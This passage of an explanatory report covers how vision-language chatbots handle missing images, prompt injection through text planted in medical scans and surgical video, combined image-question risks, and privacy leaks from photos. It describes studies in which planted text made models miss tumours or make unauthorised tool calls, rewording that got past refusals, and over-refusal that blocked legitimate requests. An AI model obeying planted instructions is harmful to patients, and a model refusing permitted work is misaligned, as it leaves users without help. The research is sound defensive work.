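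Models are much less likely to guess correctly when a question has no answer options. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, at least one of five models was right without the image on 17.5% of open-ended questions, excluding yes-or-no ones. How much models depended on the image varied widely by task. On questions about scanned documents, average accuracy was 12% without the image and 89% with it. On MicroVQA, which has exam questions about cells, it was 57% without the image and 60% with it.

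### Checking the image before the model answers

The simplest remedy for a failed upload is for the app to check that the file arrived, opens, and isn't blank. If the check fails, the app should ask for the photo again instead of sending the question. In the mole example, this would have prevented the false warning without changing the model.

Such a check can't detect whether a valid file shows the right thing. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions paired with the right image, a blank one, or a wrong one from the same or a different field. The researchers call any confident answer to a blank or unrelated picture a mirage, whereas this report uses the word only when the model received no image.

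They tried two remedies. First, they asked the model to label the image as related, unrelated or blank as well as answer the question. Second, they used a detector that combines this label with a check for blank images and a separate CLIP encoder that compares the question with patches of the image.

The paper reports mirages as a share of all requests. A quarter of the images were correct, so the highest possible share is 75%. The table converts the figures for three of the newer models to a share of only the requests with blank or wrong images.

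| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to label the image | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 9% |

The figures for the ordinary prompt are probably too high, because the judge looked only for signs of uncertainty and could count an accurate description of the wrong picture as a mirage. The paper also lists GPT-4.1 and an earlier Claude Opus in its results on answer quality, which leaves some doubt about which model versions the figures cover. Even so, asking about the image clearly seems to help, since it leaves open whether the image is suitable, whereas the Stanford team's added instruction implied that the image was there.

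The detector's checks, apart from the model's own label, add less than 0.2 seconds to an answer that takes about 2.7 seconds. But the detector mislabels roughly one input in eight, so it blocks some suitable photos. Its comparison of question and image did no better than chance at spotting a chest X-ray that belonged to another question. The right X-ray and the wrong one both show a chest, and both fit a question about lungs. A clinic could better prevent mix-ups between patients by matching each file to the patient's record.

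GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude 5.5 are newer than the models in the table and may notice bad inputs more often.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

Asadi and colleagues suggest sending each request twice, once with the image and once without. If the upload had failed, the two requests would be the same, so the answers would probably match. The team says that MARCUS, its related system for heart tests, used such comparisons to cut its mirage rate to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy.

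A match doesn't prove that the model didn't use the picture. If a user describes a typical case of scabies and the photo confirms it, "scabies" is the right answer with or without the photo. Comparing the descriptions of the image is a better test, since a model without the photo is unlikely to describe the same pattern of spots. Running this comparison for every user roughly doubles the cost, but a developer could easily do it on a few hundred test questions before releasing an app.

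### Training models to say that the image is missing

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages back to how models learn. Training rewards a model for making the correct answer likely, and the most it can gain by reading the image is

loss when ignoring images − loss when reading them = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer when the model has only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains when it also has the image. Suppose the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" in 90% of the training examples. The uncertainty is then 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if yes and no were equally common, so the X-ray can reduce it by less than half as much. Since every training question comes with a suitable image, the training data also has no examples in which the best response is to say that the image is missing.

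To fix this, the researchers add such examples. They first train the model to match questions with their images. Then they show it each of 3,000 questions four times: with the right image, a black one, a wrong one from the same field, and a wrong one from another field. The correct response in the last three cases is to decline.

This reduced confident answers to unsuitable images in all ten open models they tried. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four training runs.

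| Input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black image: answered as if valid | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different field: answered as if valid | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same field: answered as if valid | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image: refused or failed to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows the drawback, which ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% between runs that differed only in their random starting point. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, treated 2.9% of unsuitable images as valid but failed to answer 44.3% of questions that came with the right image. A blind person who wants to know what a medicine label says would find such an assistant close to useless. The trained models also refused more often as a valid image became blurrier, which is sensible if the text is illegible but frustrating if it can still be read.

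The examples with unsuitable images were essential. When the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the right images, it answered questions about 96.4% of unsuitable images as if the images were valid, up from 44.7%. Adding unanswerable questions about valid images lowered the rate only to 77.3%. A developer who fine-tunes a model only on good food or skin photos may therefore make it much worse at detecting bad images. The tests used black images rather than missing files, so they don't show whether a model trained to decline would detect that no image had arrived.

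## Images that carry hidden instructions or change the meaning of a question

A chatbot may invent a photo it never received, but someone can also cause a wrong answer deliberately by adding text to a picture before the user uploads it. This is called prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone other than the user or developer placed in its input. Even without tampering, a photo and a question that each look harmless can together form a request that the chatbot shouldn't simply answer.

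### Why a model that reads text may also obey it

Much of the text that people photograph gives instructions. A medicine label tells the patient to take one tablet twice a day, and a hospital letter tells them to stop eating at midnight. The user wants the chatbot to read these instructions out rather than follow them.

A sentence planted in an image and addressed to the chatbot reaches the model as visual tokens, just as the text on a label does, and nothing marks who wrote it. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the model knows but does not say* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The model has to tell them apart by their wording, which the attacker chooses. Ignoring all text in images would solve the problem, but the chatbot could not then read a label or a blood test report.

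### Missed tumours in the oncology study

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, measured how much harm such text could do. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. They asked four models from 2024 to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to give a reassuring answer.

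The study covered 594 attacks. The instruction was in the typed message, the image, or an earlier image in the same conversation. A doctor then judged whether each answer missed the lesion.

| Model | Lesions missed, no attack | Lesions missed, with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These figures combine all three placements, so they don't give a rate for images alone. Instructions in the typed message and in the image itself both did a lot of harm, though less to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructions in an earlier image did less harm.

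Faint text that a person could easily overlook worked about as well as obvious text in attacks on GPT-4o and Reka Core. But with the faint text, Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of the lesions, fewer than with no attack. It probably couldn't read the instruction. If so, a model that reads faint text better could be easier to attack, unless its developers also teach it which text to follow.

The study used only 18 images, and all of them showed cancer, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested for both false alarms and missed findings, using 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies. A false status line on the screen throughout the clip cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50%. Three other models, which had scored between 65% and 74%, fell to between 16% and 24%.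 When a clip showed no bleeding but the added line reported some, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy dropped from 70% to 3%.

The added lines in the surgical study stated false findings but gave no commands, so they are more like the misleading notes in the chest X-ray tests than like hidden commands. A filter that checks only for commands would miss them.

### Who could alter an image

Hospitals often receive scans from outside imaging centres, on a disc or through a server. Clusmann and colleagues point out that someone could change a file on its way to the hospital, or when the hospital sends it to the company that runs the model. They name blackmailers, malicious insiders and politically motivated hackers as possible attackers. A malicious browser extension could also change what a user sends.

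Patients who upload a photo they took of their own rash are probably at little risk from hidden instructions. The risk is higher with images from someone else, such as a scan on a disc, a screenshot from a website or a forwarded document. Markings that were not meant as instructions can also interfere. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues describe "incidental" prompt injection from marks on real pathology slides.

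Zhang and colleagues say there is little evidence about how common deliberate attacks are. The error rates above apply once an altered image has reached the model, and don't measure how likely that is.

### Why warnings and second opinions often fail

The easiest defence is to add a reminder to the prompt. Clusmann and colleagues told the models to follow the highest ethical standards. This reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 35 to 15 out of 54, but didn't significantly help the other three models. Adding a second copy of the model to check for malicious content didn't protect those three either. The second copy received the same image, so the planted text could mislead it too.

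Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, found the same weakness in teams of medical agents that read written patient records. One planted passage changed 61% of the correct answers from a team running on Llama, compared with 52% for Llama alone. Teams running on Qwen did slightly better than Qwen alone. For the Llama team, the rate was still 61% with a warning and 62% with markers around the patient record. The best existing detector lowered the rate to 24%, but it often missed passages that cited an expert consensus, because they read like ordinary clinical opinions.

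Models that had followed a planted passage rejected it 84% to 89% of the time when asked separately whether the patient's findings supported it. Sakib and colleagues used this to build a defence that separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. It then removes any judgment that the findings don't support, and the team decides again. The Llama team's rate fell to 7%, and its accuracy without an attack barely changed.

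This defence would be harder to use with images, because a false "no bleeding" looks like a finding. Planted text can also distort the model's description of the picture. In the surgical study, o4-mini assessed blood flow correctly in 73% of runs without the false line and 37% with it. A system would therefore need to describe a copy of the image with the text covered, then compare that description with the text.

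### Training a model to separate instructions from data

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tackle the problem in training. The app puts trusted requests in one part of the input and outside material in another, and the model learns to take orders only from the trusted part. The researchers add attacks to ordinary training examples and aim for this result:

p_ideal(answer | request, data with attack) = p_original(answer | request, data without attack)

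The right-hand side is easy to calculate because the researchers have the clean version of every example. An older method, Meta-SecAlign, instead keeps the trained model's behavior under attack close to the original's. This limits how much the model improves, because the original often follows the attacker's instructions.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to resist attacks using only text examples, but the training also protected it against attacks in images. Attackers who could revise their image up to 1,600 times succeeded against the original model in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on their goal, but never against the trained version. The model's score for reading documents fell only slightly after training, from 96.0% to 95.2%.

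The image attacks tried to extract private information or trigger unauthorised actions rather than hide a tumour. A text test was closer to the medical problem. The planted passage contained an instruction to give a wrong but plausible diagnosis, and the trained model still correctly diagnosed haemorrhoids. In 481 cases where the attacker's request resembled the user's, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, down from 59%. The attacks that still worked often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. The method also depends on the app labelling outside material correctly.

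### Screening images and answers

A doctor who reads only the chatbot's answer is unlikely to notice that something is missing. Hauke and colleagues attacked the open model Gemma 3 to make it leave out a disease or add a drug recommendation. Two doctors read the answers that left out a disease and flagged almost none of them.

The researchers then used a second model to translate Gemma's internal activity into plain language, and a third to check the translation for signs of manipulation. With altered images, this caught 15 to 18 of 19 attacks, depending on the type, while checking the answers alone caught 4 to 10. There was at most one false alarm among 19 clean images. But the method caught only 7 of 50 attacks in one text condition, and it needs access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have.

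Some attacks contain no readable text. The attacker calculates small changes to the pixels that push the model towards a chosen answer. *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) screens for these attacks with two tests. One removes the most unusual parts of the encoded image and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. The other checks whether the answer stays likely when an unrelated question, such as a simple sum, replaces the user's. If an answer fails either test, the system writes a new one without the unusual parts.

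AVERT cut the success rate of attacks on four open models from 86–90% to at most 0.6%, and the models kept at least 96% of their usefulness. Cleaning every image with a separate program stopped all the attacks, but three of the four models lost about a third of their usefulness, largely because the cleaning erased fine text. That would make it a poor choice for someone who needs a medicine label read. Attackers who knew how AVERT worked still succeeded up to 26% of the time.

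As with melanoma, even a good screen raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 uploads carry an attack, and a screen catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of clean images:

attacks caught = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Only about 1 alert in 57 would be correct. An alert should therefore trigger a minor step, such as generating a new answer, as in AVERT, rather than a refusal. The chatbot could also tell the user that text in the scan contradicts the picture, and ask where it came from. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally gave such a warning in the surgical study.

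### Limiting what the chatbot can do

Developers can also restrict what the chatbot can do. If it can't send email, an image can't make it email a patient's record to an attacker. Chen and colleagues found that the original Qwen model made unauthorised tool calls in 96% of image attacks, so requiring the user to confirm each action would be worthwhile even with a well-trained model.

Such limits don't help when the answer itself is harmful, as when it misses a tumour. A radiologist should then examine the original scan before reading the AI's report. Just approving a fluent report is a much weaker check, because the doctors in the study by Hauke and colleagues rarely spotted what was missing.

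### When a harmless picture and question combine

None of these defences helps if the photo is genuine and the user wrote the question. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (Deng, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies "cross-modal implicit risks", in which the image and the request each look benign but together reveal a possible hazard. In one example, a user asks where the elevator is and sends a photo of a hallway with visible flames. The small open model Qwen3-VL-4B suggested where the elevator might be and didn't mention the fire.

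A filter that checks the picture and the words separately can't catch this. Training the model to be suspicious isn't a good solution either. When Deng and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B existing safety notes about each request, many of which contained guesses about hidden motives, the share of answers that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%, and the share that were both safe and helpful fell from 25.0% to 11.7%.

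The researchers therefore wrote new notes for 1,447 image-and-question pairs. Each note describes what the picture and words show, what remains unclear, which innocent explanations fit, and what information could be dangerous and under what conditions. The notes contain no guesses about motives and no instructions to refuse. With these notes, 12.1% of answers opened with a refusal and 41.7% were both safe and helpful.

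A deployed chatbot won't have such notes, so the model has to learn to do without them. During training, one copy of the model (the teacher) receives the notes and another (the student) doesn't. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's:

loss = average over tokens of KL(p_teacher(next token | image, question, notes, answer so far) ‖ p_student(next token | image, question, answer so far))

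KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The researchers also mixed in 2,500 ordinary examples to preserve the model's other abilities. After training, they discarded the teacher and the notes.

The table shows the share of answers that an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the top safety mark and at least 2 out of 3 for helpfulness. VLGuard and SPA-VL are older safety training datasets, which the researchers used to train the same model.

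| Test | Original model | VLGuard | SPA-VL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined image-and-text risks (SIUO and HoliSafe) | 43.9% | 40.8% | 50.3% | 53.5% |
| Requests that depend on the situation shown (MSSBench) | 39.0% | 32.5% | 35.5% | 39.0% |
| Harmless requests that look sensitive (MOSSBench) | 29.3% | 8.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% |

The new method beat the original model in two of these tests and tied with it in the third. Its lead over SPA-VL is small, and on MOSSBench it is only two answers out of 300. But it needed 1,447 safety examples, compared with 30,000 for SPA-VL. Nearly half of its answers to combined risks were still inadequate, although larger commercial models may do better.

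One example is a photo of unidentified mushrooms with a request for cooking tips. The VLGuard version refused. The original model warned that they looked like death caps, a deadly species, although a photo may not be enough to tell. The model trained with the new notes said it couldn't identify them and that some mushrooms are deadly, then gave cooking methods for any mushrooms the user was sure were safe. This is more helpful than a refusal, but someone who wrongly believes their mushrooms are safe could take it as permission to eat them.

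### A photo of pills and the question "Is this enough?"

Suppose a user sends a photo of several dozen loose white tablets and asks, "Is this enough?" They may be packing for a holiday, filling a pill box for a parent, or considering an overdose, and neither the photo nor the words show which.

A clarifying question is the natural response, but it shouldn't delay help in an emergency. The chatbot could ask what the tablets are for and, in the same message, say that anyone who has taken too many or is thinking of harming themselves should contact emergency services or a crisis line now. It shouldn't estimate how many tablets would be dangerous.

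If the user answers that they are going away for two weeks and the label says two tablets three times a day, the rest is arithmetic:

2 × 3 × 14 = 84 tablets

The user could be lying about the holiday, but the chatbot can help without establishing their motive, because this answer only repeats the prescribed dose and doesn't reveal what amount would cause harm. Deng and colleagues deliberately did not include instructions to ask questions in their notes, so their results support careful, conditional answers more than clarifying questions.

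### What a refusal costs

Refusing every question about a photo of pills would also turn away the holidaymaker and the carer. A parent trying to find out whether a toddler has swallowed any tablets could lose minutes to a refusal when they should be calling a poison centre. A blind user may have no other quick way to find out which tablets they are holding. VisionPal's refusals to read private letters followed a rule meant to protect people, but prevented them from getting their own information.

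Crude safety training can make this much worse, as VLGuard's low score on harmless but sensitive-looking requests showed. Medical pictures are especially likely to trigger safety rules because they often show blood, wounds or naked skin. Clusmann and colleagues had to drop Gemini 1.5 from their study because its safeguards blocked radiology images. By February 2026, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro accepted every clip in the surgical study, while Qwen 2.5-VL withheld 7% of its answers.

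Defences against prompt injection can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of a set of harmless agent tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and attribute much of the difference to excessive refusals. Those tasks weren't medical, but a chatbot could similarly refuse to help a patient whose scan carries an odd label.

When a chatbot has to withhold information, it should withhold only that information. It can decline to say how many tablets would be dangerous and still read out the name on the packet, repeat the dose on the label and tell the user how to reach a pharmacist or poison centre.

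## What a photograph reveals beyond the question asked

A user can send a chatbot far more information than a question requires, even if the answer is correct and harmless. A photo of a rash, taken in the bathroom, may also show a face in the mirror, a letter on the shelf and a child in the doorway. Phones often save GPS coordinates in the image file too, and these can reach the company even if the model doesn't receive them.

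### Identifying a person and inferring facts about them

A face, a name on a letter or an unusual tattoo can identify someone directly. A chatbot can also deduce private facts, such as location or income, from other details in an image, even when nobody is in the picture. This is called attribute inference. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4V recognised a Green Bay Packers logo on the wall of a student's room and inferred that the student probably lived in Wisconsin, which blurring faces wouldn't have prevented.

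In an early study of models that are now old, Tömekçe and colleagues took photos from Reddit, most of them without people, and labelled 554 facts about the people who had posted them, such as age, occupation and marital status. The best model inferred 77.6% of these facts correctly. Some models refused up to 54.5% of plain requests, but rewording the requests got around the refusals.

Some facts are much easier to infer than others. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that, on a synthetic benchmark combining posts with images, Gemini scored 99.82 out of 100 for sex, while no model reached 6 for income. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) includes health status among the traits that images can reveal. A user who sends a diet chatbot a photo of lunch with an insulin pen beside the plate has disclosed diabetes without mentioning it. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) notes that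 several photos together support a fuller profile than any one of them. People who use a chatbot regularly may send it hundreds of photos.

### How precisely models can locate a photo

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models could locate 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, after removing famous landmarks and anything that stated the location. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the photos within 1 kilometre of where they were taken and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, at about 17 cents per photo. GPT-5-mini placed 17.0% and 48.4% within the same distances. Climate, vegetation and building density mostly narrowed down the region, while precise answers tended to depend on small local details.

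For *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025), researchers took 500 photos in California that imitated selfies and pictures of homes. Given three guesses, GPT-5 came within about 560 metres of the correct location for 22% of them. Excluding Claude, which often didn't give an address, the reasoning models in the study were about twice as accurate at this distance as people without geolocation experience. Models did much worse when the clues appeared only in reflections, placing about 4% of those photos correctly with one guess.

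These results don't apply to a close-up of a rash against a plain wall, which contains very few clues about where it was taken. The person who took a photo usually knows where they took it, so the danger comes from other people, such as a stalker who uploads a photo that the victim posted online, or a thief who obtains images from a company that kept them.

Shi and colleagues also built a defence that replaces details revealing a photo's location with ones that suggest a different place. It cut Gemini 3 Flash's success rate at locating photos to within 1 kilometre from 25.7% to 3.8%. The defence may suit holiday photos, but invented details are a bad idea in a photo that someone wants medical advice about, where a black box would at least show that something is missing.

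### Sending only what the question needs

Data minimisation means sending or keeping only the information that the task needs. With a photo, that depends on the question. A chatbot can tell the colour of a jacket without reading the name badge pinned to it, but has to read the badge if the user asks what is written there. Hiding every badge would make that question unanswerable, and cropping the photo to the jacket would needlessly expose the name when the user asks only about the colour.

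Zaree, Katevas and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs*, describe a system called QGVM that adjusts to the question. It came out in November 2026. QGVM is meant to run on the user's side, where it processes the photo in four steps before anything goes to the chatbot:

1. A detector finds the objects that the question refers to and draws boxes around them.
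2. Other detectors search the whole photo for eight kinds of sensitive content: faces, licence plates, text, screens, documents, tattoos, medicine labels, and signs that reveal the location.
3. A small language model receives the question without the photo. For each of the eight kinds, it judges whether the chatbot must see that content to answer.
4. Software blacks out sensitive content that the question doesn't need. It also blacks out the background, unless the question is about the whole scene or the first step found no object.

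The third step produces a score for each kind of content:

p = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

Here "yes" and "no" are the language model's raw scores for those two answers. Content counts as needed if p is above 0.2. Even then, an item normally stays visible only if at least half of it lies inside one of the boxes, so a question about one person's face doesn't expose other people's faces.

QGVM has a more detailed rule for text. If the text score is above 0.2, QGVM leaves all the text in the relevant region visible. If the score is between 0.03 and 0.2, the language model judges each piece of text separately. Below 0.03, text usually stays hidden.

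The chatbot receives the edited photo, the question, and a note explaining that the black areas are deliberate. Without the note, one open model's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 54.9%. QGVM doesn't change the question, so it doesn't protect a user who types their name and diagnosis.

### What QGVM hides and what it costs

Zaree and colleagues tested QGVM on 149 of the California photos with 256 questions, none of which were about the location. A second set, Scene-Privacy, had 186 questions about 65 photos and screenshots with faces or private text. The table compares QGVM with sending the whole photo, hiding all sensitive content regardless of the question, and cropping to the object the question is about.

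| Measure | Whole photo | Hide all sensitive content | Crop to object | QGVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California photos: GPT-6.1 Sol answers correctly | 82.6% | 41.7% | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| California photos: GPT-6.1 Sol locates within 1 km | 25.7% | 6.7% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| California photos: Claude Opus 5.5 locates within 25 km | 58.3% | 23.0% | 32.6% | 34.2% |
| Scene-Privacy: GPT-6.1 Sol answers correctly | 86.7% | 30.4% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
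| Scene-Privacy: software recognises an unneeded face | 98.9% | 0.0% | 57.4% | 4.5% |
| Scene-Privacy: a model reads unneeded private text | 80.2% | 10.0% | 45.8% | 23.3% |

Hiding everything sensitive ruins more than half of the answers, while cropping leaves most faces recognisable. QGVM protects faces much better than cropping, with about the same answer quality, but its protection is far from complete. Nearly a quarter of the private text was still readable, and Claude Opus 5.5 located about a third of the California photos to within 25 kilometres.

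The rise from 82.6% to 85.3% doesn't show that hiding things improves answers. When GPT-6.1 Sol answered questions about identical images twice, the grades matched in only 106 of 117 cases, so a difference this small could be noise. The grades also came from a small language model, and nobody had checked them by hand.

A more direct test used 99 pairs of questions about the same sensitive item, where only the first question required the item for an answer. QGVM kept the item for the first question and hid it for the second in 69.6% of pairs, compared with 29.1% for cropping.

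QGVM did worst at reading private text, a task that matters a great deal for medicine labels. On questions that required it in a separate collection of photos with private objects, only 56.8% of the answers from QGVM's edited photos matched those from the originals, compared with 81.5% for cropping. Of the reading failures the researchers examined, 68% began in the third step, mostly because the language model was too strict about which text was needed.

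### The dose on a pill bottle

A woman with arthritis might photograph a bottle of methotrexate and ask a chatbot, "How many of these do I take?" The chatbot can read out the dose using only the drug name, strength and directions on the label.

| On the label | Needed for the dose? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate 2.5 mg | Yes | Probably arthritis, psoriasis or cancer |
| Take 4 tablets once a week | Yes | Little beyond the drug name |
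| Her name | No | Who she is |
| Her address | No | Where she lives |
| Prescriber, at a rheumatology clinic | No | That the illness is probably arthritis |

Ideal redaction would keep the first two rows and hide the other three, but QGVM might well not do this. A plain request to read a label would probably give text a score above 0.2, and QGVM would then leave her name and address visible along with the dose. A close-up makes this more likely, because QGVM ignores any box that covers more than half of the photo and then treats all content of a needed kind as relevant.

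Judging each line of text separately would hide more, but it can hide lines needed to answer the question. When Zaree and colleagues made QGVM judge lines this way for every question, the share of reading answers preserved fell from 56.0% to 38.1%, while the share of unneeded private text that a model could still read fell only from 13.5% to 8.7%.

On this bottle, such a mistake could be fatal. If "once a week" is on its own line and the software hides it, the chatbot receives "Take 4 tablets" and may assume that she takes them every day:

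correct weekly dose = 4 × 2.5 mg = 10 mg

weekly dose if taken daily = 7 × 10 mg = 70 mg

Taking methotrexate daily by mistake can kill. As with the hidden digit on the blind woman's label, the chatbot should ask for the missing part rather than guess.

Even if a patient hides everything else on a photographed prescription label, the drug name narrows her illness to a few possibilities. Hiding the prescriber helps a little, because the word "rheumatology" would show which one she has. Hiding her name helps less than it seems to if she is signed in to an account that already has it.

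The name on the label can also matter for safety, because nothing else on it would show that she had picked up her husband's bottle by mistake. An app could check on the phone whether the name is the owner's and send only "matches" or "doesn't match". If she can read the label, she can also type the drug, the strength and the full directions, which discloses less than any photo, but many blind users don't have that option.

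### Showing the user what an edit will change

Chaudhari, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models*, leave the decision to the user. Their system, from April 2026, finds sensitive objects and makes a blurred and a masked version of the photo for each. It then shows the user two numbers for every version:

privacy gain = leakage in the original answer − leakage in the new answer

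utility loss = 1 − similarity between the two answers

With a preview, the woman could notice that "once a week" had disappeared. She might not notice this from the numbers, because the similarity score compares the overall meaning of two answers. "Take 4 tablets once a week" and "take 4 tablets" could score as nearly the same.

The evaluation was also narrow. It used 736 photos of 11 famous landmarks and the old LLaVA-1.5 model, and no users chose between versions. After blurring, 90% of the answers were in the lowest leakage group, compared with 86% after masking. For a question about marital status, editing the photo increased the measured leakage on average, possibly because the model made something up. The preview also protects users only if the comparison runs on their device. The paper's workflow keeps the original photo on the device, but the online model answers questions about every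 edited version before the user picks one.

### Keeping the picture on a pair of smart glasses

Smart glasses make the problem harder because the wearer may not notice everything the camera records. *SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that sends no pictures from the glasses. A vision encoder on the glasses turns each image into visual tokens, and a small learned step alters the tokens to remove private information. The system then compresses the tokens and sends them to a language model elsewhere, which uses them to answer.

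With unprotected tokens, 36.7% of the language model's replies to questions about private facts contained the exact fact. The SAGE protection reduced this to 10.9%. But when other correct wordings also counted, the rate fell only from 48.2% to 34.8%. SAGE also reduced the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 59.3% to 52.1%. The glasses needed 9.7 seconds to process each picture, down from 16.0 seconds with an earlier version of the protection.

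SAGE's learned step doesn't receive the question, so unlike QGVM it can't keep a name for one request and hide it for the next. SAGE also needs a language model that accepts its tokens, while QGVM produces an ordinary picture that works with any chatbot. A user can check QGVM's black boxes by looking at the picture, but nobody can tell what information is left in SAGE's altered numbers by reading them.

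### When information goes where people don't expect

All three systems treat privacy mainly as a matter of how much information gets out. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends instead on whether information flows the way people expect in a given setting. That depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects a pharmacist to read the label on their medicine, but not to tell the patient's employer what it says.

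Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to location in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* For each of 1,200 photos, annotators decided whether a model should give the exact location, only the city or country, or no location. A tourist at a landmark has probably chosen to share the place, while people at a protest may be in danger if a model names their location. When asked directly where each photo was taken, GPT-5 47.6% of the time gave more detail than the annotators thought appropriate.

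The models often seemed able to identify the right level of location detail but didn't keep to it in their answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right level for 66.6% of photos in a multiple-choice question that came with guidelines, but its ordinary answers matched that level only 47.5% of the time. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, found a similar gap in four open models, where a simple classifier could predict the appropriate level from a model's internal activity more accurately than the model's own answers matched it. Adjusting that activity cut excessive disclosure by Qwen3.5-4B from 43.6% to 30.7% of answers. However, the annotators in both studies followed the same written rules, which told them to withhold the location by default in cases such as photos of children, so the "right" answers partly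 reflect the researchers' own judgment.

Suppose a man in a dermatology waiting room photographs his arm to ask a chatbot about it, and the picture includes a woman sitting behind him. She expects other patients to see her there, but she doesn't expect a technology company to receive evidence that she is seeing a skin doctor, and nobody has asked her permission. He can crop her out without losing anything the chatbot needs to answer his question.

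The case is different if he asks, "What's wrong with that woman's skin?" Her face is now needed to answer him, so QGVM would try to keep it visible. Zaree and colleagues say that deciding whether the user may disclose something is outside the system's scope. A chatbot therefore needs a separate rule about bystanders, because a filter based only on the question treats nosy and legitimate questions alike. Few studies address such cases. *Position* (2025) surveyed work on privacy and language models and found that only 5.8% of it dealt with inferring facts about people from indirect clues. Li and colleagues add that protecting the tokens doesn't replace consent or a visible sign that the glasses are recording.

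It is hard to judge whether sending a chatbot a photo of a child's rash is acceptable. Parents normally share such details with a doctor, who has a duty of confidentiality. Asking a chatbot serves the same purpose, which is a good reason to accept it, but the photo goes to a company with its own rules on keeping images and training on them. The child can't agree to this and may have to live with the record for decades. Posting the same photo on a public forum would be much worse, because strangers with no duty of care would see it.

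The parent can reduce the risk by photographing only the affected skin, without the face, school uniform or bedroom. They should still describe what the crop leaves out. Swelling around the lips, for instance, can be a sign of a dangerous allergic reaction, which a close-up of an arm won't show. The chatbot should discuss the rash without guessing where the child lives or goes to school.

### Why removing names doesn't make a medical image anonymous

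De-identification usually starts with the name, date of birth and hospital number, which may be in the file's data or printed on the image. These are fairly easy to remove once software has found them, but identifying features of the body are harder to remove. A CT or MRI scan of the head contains the shape of the face, and a relative can recognise someone by a birthmark or scar as easily as by a name.

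Sometimes the part of a photograph that identifies a person is also the medical evidence. A chatbot can't assess a rash across the nose and cheeks if a black box covers the face. Covering only the eyes leaves the rash visible, but a friend may still recognise the person, and the cover could hide redness that would help with the diagnosis. A rare disease can also narrow down who the person is to very few people, especially alongside a date and a town.

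Automatic detection of private information can flag too much. In *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to look for 67 kinds of private information in 8,000 photos. The models seldom missed anything that human annotators had marked, but they often reported things the annotators hadn't. When all three models reported that a person's age group was visible and the annotator hadn't, a second check found the models right 64% of the time. For gender, the figure was only 18%, often because the models had reacted to statues, drawings or dolls. A tool that hid everything such models report would also hide a lot of harmless detail, which in a medical photo could include something a doctor needs.

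QGVM has the opposite gap, because its eight kinds of sensitive content include medicine labels and tattoos but not rashes, scars or birthmarks. If someone asks about the colour of a short-sleeved shirt, QGVM could hide the wearer's face but still send an image that shows the psoriasis on their elbow. The three teams tested their systems on everyday photos, screenshots and documents rather than scans or clinical skin photographs, so nobody yet knows how much diagnostic detail the systems would remove from medical images. Until someone measures that, a person should compare the edited image with the original before a chatbot receives it. For example, a mask over a tattoo is acceptable only if the whole border of a mole beside the tattoo stays visible.

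## Grok, ChatGPT Health and the handling of medical images by companies

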